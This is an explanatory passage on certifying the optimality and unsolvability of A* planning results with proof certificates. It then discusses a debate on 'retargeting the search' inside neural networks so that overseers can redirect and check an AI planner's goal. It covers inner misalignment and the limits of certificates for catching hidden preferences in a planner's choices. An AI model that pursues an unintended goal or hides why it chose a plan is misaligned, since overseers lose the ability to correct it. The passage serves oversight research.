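The first and third statements are clearly true. The second requires checking four steps. From S, the robot reaches A at a cost of at least 4 and B at a cost of at least 5. It reaches G at a cost of at least 10 through A and at least 11 through B. All these pairs are in the table, so no plan costs less than 10. The table also includes B at a cost of 4, although the robot can't get there for less than 5. Extra pairs like this don't invalidate the bound as long as the three statements hold.

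No property of this kind exists for a bound of 11, because it would have to hold for S at 0, then for A at 4 and for G at 10, which is below the bound. In general, a suitable property exists exactly when no plan costs less than B, as Dold and colleagues note in their slides *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (2025).

A full table would be far too long for most tasks, so the certificate describes the property with *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, which are inequalities with whole-number coefficients and variables that are either 0 or 1. Each fact about the state and each binary digit of the cost has its own variable. A cost of at least 10, for example, is written as 8c₃ + 4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ ≥ 10. A second set of variables describes the state and cost after an action.

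The proofs derive new inequalities from old ones by simple rules. One rule adds multiples of two inequalities. Another divides an inequality by a whole number and rounds up, which turns 2x + 2y ≥ 1 into x + y ≥ 1. A third is to assume the opposite of the claim and work out which values that forces, until two conflict. A general-purpose program called VeriPB can check such proofs. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriPB and its formally verified backend, CakePB.

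The verifier receives the original task, the plan's cost from the validator, and the certificate. It confirms that the constraints encode the task correctly and then checks the three proofs. This takes at most polynomial time in the size of the task and certificate.

### How A* writes the certificate

Dold and colleagues modify A* to record its reasoning during the search:

1. When A* explores a state with path cost g, it records that the property holds for this state at a cost of g or more.
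2. When A* discards a path because it already knows one to the same state that costs no more, it records a short proof that the earlier entry covers the discarded path.
3. When the heuristic evaluates a state n, it supplies a small certificate of its own. This proves that a robot that has spent at least B − h(n) on reaching n can't get to the goal for a total below B.
4. When A* stops, it combines the entries for explored states with the heuristic's certificates for states still on the open list.

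The value of B isn't available until A* has found a plan, so A* uses placeholders during the search and defines them at the end. This procedure produces the table for the small map. A* explores nodes S, A and G at costs of 0, 4 and 10. Node B stays on the open list, and its heuristic value of 6 gives the entry 10 − 6 = 4.

The third step determines which heuristics qualify. The heuristic must be admissible, and pseudo-Boolean constraints must be able to express its reasoning efficiently. Dold and colleagues show this for two heuristics:

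- Pattern databases, the tables of distances for a simplified task, need only one property for all states. It holds for a state whose simplified version is at distance d from the goal if the cost so far is at least B − d. The proof relies on the distances being consistent.
- *h^max* ignores the facts that actions remove, and it treats a set of facts as no harder to achieve than the hardest one. It needs a new property for every state that it evaluates.

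Dold and colleagues expect the method to cover many other planning techniques but have not yet shown this.

A preference term that makes the heuristic inadmissible can prevent the planner from certifying its result, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false bound. With the penalty p(A) = 4, A* returns the route through B at a cost of 12 and never explores A, whose heuristic value is now 9. To certify that 12 is optimal, the heuristic would have to supply a proof that every route reaching A at a cost of at least 12 − 9 = 3 has a total cost of at least 12. But the robot can reach A at a cost of 4 and finish at a total cost of 10. No valid proof exists, so the verifier would reject whatever the planner wrote.

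### The cost of writing and checking proofs

Dold and colleagues prove that writing the certificate slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that generating the heuristic's own proofs also adds at most a constant factor. They didn't measure that constant. The available measurements for planning come from Mugdan and colleagues, who tested an earlier proof system on 1,827 benchmark tasks. They allowed the planner 30 minutes per task and the verifier four hours per certificate.

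| Number of tasks | A* with h = 0 | A* with h^max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved without writing a certificate | 700 | 793 |
| Solved with a certificate | 620 | 652 |
| Certificate verified | 607 | 558 |

Writing certificates made the planner about ten times slower on average. The verifier found no errors, and it failed to verify some certificates only because it ran out of time or memory. Certificates for h^max tend to be larger because they need a separate proof for every state that A* left unexplored due to its heuristic value.

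Mugdan and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They added a cost counter to the task, removed all actions that would take the counter to C* or above, and had a planner prove that the new task had no solution. The proof can take exponentially longer than finding the plan. In a task where the planner must switch on 20 lights, A* with a strong heuristic finds the plan after 20 explorations, but the proof requires more than a million.

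Researchers have measured how much time the newer kind of proof takes in other optimization problems. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tested it on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. Writing the proof added 19% to the median solving time, but for a tenth of the problems the solver took more than 4.6 times as long. Checking took 43 times as long as solving in the median case, which the paper describes as too slow for practical use. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) found that writing the proof added a median of 11% to the solving time and that checking took about six times as long as solving. An overseer who wants certificates therefore has to allow time for checking as well as for the search.

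The second paper also shows why the checks are worthwhile. They revealed that Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, had wrongly reported optimality nine times across four problems. Another solver, Exact SCIP, gave four wrong results.

### The machine-checked theory

*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, June 2026) gives machine-checked proofs of the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle. It proves that if a certificate with bound B is valid, every plan costs at least B. It also proves that a finished A* run yields a valid certificate with either pattern databases or h^max. For pattern databases, the proof assumes only that goal states have distance zero in the table and that the table's distances are consistent.

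AI models wrote most of the formalization. Traytel guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the first part, up to the theorem that valid certificates are correct. Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little interaction.

The formalization simplifies one rule. VeriPB follows forced values until two conflict, whereas Traytel allows any logically valid conclusion in a single step. Every certificate in the original paper remains valid under this broader rule, but the formalization can't confirm claims about the length of proofs, so the claim that A* can write certificates efficiently still depends on the proofs in the original paper.

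### Checking a report of failure

A similar certificate can prove that no plan exists. It describes a set of states that includes the start, has no goal state, and includes every state that an action can reach from inside the set. In the earlier example where the route through B was closed and a person had vetoed A, the planner wrongly reported failure. It could not have certified that report, because the steps from S to A and from A to G are legal, so any such set would have to include the goal G.

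*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends machine-checked verification of unsolvability to tasks in which actions take time. An overseer who receives a certified report that no plan exists doesn't need to know whether the planner discarded options on someone's advice.

### A bound on any plan

A lower bound is also useful when the plan is not optimal. Suppose a validator confirms a plan of cost U and a verifier confirms a lower bound B above zero. The cheapest plan costs at least B, so

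U = (U/B) × B ≤ (U/B) × C*

The plan therefore costs at most U/B times the optimum. This argument applies to a plan from any source, including greedy search, a language model or a person.

Before any search, the heuristic's own certificate for the start proves a bound of 9, which gives the route through B on the small map a factor of 12/9. After A* explores S and A, the bound rises to 10 and the factor falls to 12/10, the smallest any certificate can prove.

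One planner can find a plan by following a person's preferences in any way, while a separate planner ignores the preferences and proves the bound by running A* with an admissible heuristic. Dold and colleagues describe certificates for completed A* runs, but their construction also works if the search reopens states and stops early. The bound B is then f_min, the smallest g + h among open states, so every open state has g + h ≥ B, as the heuristic's certificates require. Focal search with reopening could use the same construction to certify its lower bound.

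To show that a plan of cost U is within a factor w of the optimum, an overseer needs a lower bound of at least U/w on the optimal cost. For the plan of cost 12 and a factor of 1.25, that is 9.6. To prove this bound, A* has to explore every state it reaches with an f below 9.6. When the plan is close to optimal and w is close to 1, this can take almost as much work as finding an optimal plan. If the search runs out of time, the overseer can't tell whether the plan costs more than w times the optimum or the bound is just too weak.

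### What certificates leave open

A certificate doesn't show why the planner chose one permitted plan over another. If the overseer allows a factor of 1.25, both routes on the small map pass. The certificate for the route through B would be the same whether a resident had asked for quiet, the heuristic had a bug, or someone wanted the robot to pass a particular door. Even a proof of optimality doesn't show why the planner chose a plan when several have the lowest cost. The overseer can lower the permitted factor, but that also leaves less room for legitimate preferences.

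Certificates also take the model and the objective as given, so they would not have revealed the wrongly listed floor tile in the benchmark task, or that the delivery robot's objective left out the risk of a spilled drink.

Research on other kinds of optimization has the same limit. *RPX* (2026) presents a way to certify that an AI agent's reformulation of a mathematical model has the right relation to the original, but notes that someone must still check separately whether the model matches the description in words. In *The Refutation Gap* (2026), a checked proof shows that a logical formula has no solution, but it doesn't cover the argument for leaving some candidates out of that formula. The verifier of Dold and colleagues closes part of this gap by confirming that the constraints encode the planning task, but people must still judge whether the task describes the real world.

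### The proposal to retarget the search

A planner with a certified result may still be pursuing a goal that its overseer no longer wants. In an explicit planner such as A*, the overseer can replace the goal test and the costs. This is harder in a trained neural network, because any goal or search it contains is encoded in unlabelled parameters.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to redirect such a system in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and has three steps:

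1. Find the network's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the part of the network that searches for plans.
3. Set that part's goal to the concept from the first step.

Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and contains a general search process that accepts different goals. If both assumptions hold, the method removes the *inner alignment problem*, in which a trained system pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. People would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thinks developers would probably have to repeat the retargeting during training.

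In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that important systems would contain such a search, because search takes more computation than heuristics and training favours efficiency. A system might consider only ten plans and pick the best, in which case generating the plans would be most of the work. Shah added that even an A*-like system would be hard to redirect, because people would have to change both its goal and its heuristic. Shah called A* heuristics "incredibly specific to the setting and goal" and saw no clear way to produce one for the new goal.

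Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics from the problem itself by *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of the constraints. If the system ignores a maze's walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a heuristic for the real maze, whatever the start and goal. Wentworth developed the argument in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), which argues that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time does well to choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

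Leon Lang, commenting on the follow-up, pointed out that "relax the problem" is an incomplete instruction because the system must already have some idea of which constraints to ignore. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, had previously argued that training does not select for internal search. Vendrov now considered A*-like algorithms substantially more likely, but still rejected Wentworth's argument that training favours them because they are compact.

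Shah and Wentworth had also been imagining different systems. Shah first imagined a network that runs one search for one fixed goal, so training could build in shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth meant a search process that the network calls repeatedly with different subproblems, and proposed changing only the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but still expected real systems to be more specialized.

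A different commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose heuristics estimate who will win. If someone asked it to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, those estimates would no longer help, and it would probably have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. The commenter expected a retargeted system to lose to systems specialized for their goals. Another replied that this matters less if people can retarget all the relevant systems, because even inefficient pursuit of human values might then be good enough.

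### Testing the dispute with the theorems of search

We can settle part of this dispute with theorems about search. The argument below applies those theorems but is not a published result. It assumes that the overseer can find and replace the system's goal test, costs and heuristic.

Whether an explicit planner can switch goals without rebuilding its heuristic depends on the heuristic. FF's heuristic and h^max use relaxation and take the goal as an input, so they work for a new goal immediately. Goldberg and Harrelson's landmark distances describe the road network, so they can be used for any destination. A pattern database, much like Stockfish's endgame tables, stores distances to one goal, so the planner has to rebuild it for a new one.

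Without a good heuristic, the planner can always use h = 0, which is admissible for every goal. Given enough time and memory, A* with this heuristic returns an optimal plan for the new goal. If the search runs to completion, Shah's objection is therefore about how much effort the search takes, not whether the planner pursues the new goal. Tests by Pereira and colleagues showed that this effort can matter a great deal.

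Suppose the overseer changes the goal on the small map from G to a new place N, which is 9 from A and 3 from B. No path leads out of G. The shortest plan is now S, B, N, with a total distance of 8, while the plan through A has a distance of 13. The table gives the old heuristic, made for G, and a new admissible one, made for N.

| State | Old heuristic | New heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 9 | 7 |
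| A | 5 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 3 |
| N | 3 | 0 |

The old heuristic still favours A and G. Its effect depends on how the planner uses it.

| Planner | Route | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A* with the new heuristic | S, B, N | 8 |
| Focal search, w = 1.25, with the old heuristic as its ranking | S, B, N | 8 |
| Focal search, w = 1.7, with the same ranking | S, A, N | 13 |
| Greedy search with the old heuristic | S, A, N | 13 |
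| One step of lookahead with the old heuristic | S, A, G | never reaches N |

Both focal searches use the new heuristic to decide which states are eligible. After exploring S, f_min is 8 and A has f = 12. With w = 1.25 the limit is 10, so the planner can't explore A. With w = 1.7 the limit is 13.6, and the planner follows the old ranking to A and then to N. The old preference still influences the plan, but it can't raise the cost above 1.7 times the new optimum.

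Greedy search reaches N because its goal test has changed, but no bound limits the cost of its plan. The planner with one step of lookahead does worst. At S it compares 4 + 5 for A with 5 + 6 for B and moves to A. At A it compares 6 + 0 for G with 9 + 3 for N, so it moves to G, the old goal, and gets stuck. Its heuristic acts as part of its objective, so replacing the goal test alone doesn't redirect it.

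A* with the old heuristic happens to find the plan of cost 8, but the limit on the plan's cost depends on how far the old heuristic overestimates the distance to the new goal. If the old heuristic gave B a value of 20, A* would instead return the route through A, at a cost of 13.

Shah's system that considers only ten plans is harder to redirect. If its existing method of generating plans produces one suitable for the new goal once in a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is suitable is at most 1%. Changing the rule that picks among the ten plans can't help when all of them are unsuitable. The overseer would have to change how the system generates plans, or add a search that can reach the plans it leaves out.

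The overseer can also check a redirected planner's results without knowing what remains of its old preferences. A validator with the new goal rejects the route S, A, G because it doesn't end at N. It accepts the greedy planner's route and reports a cost of 13. The new heuristic gives a lower bound of 7 on the optimal cost before any search, and exploring S raises the bound to 8. The overseer therefore knows that the route costs at most 13/8, or about 1.63, times the new optimum, and can reject it if that ratio is too high.
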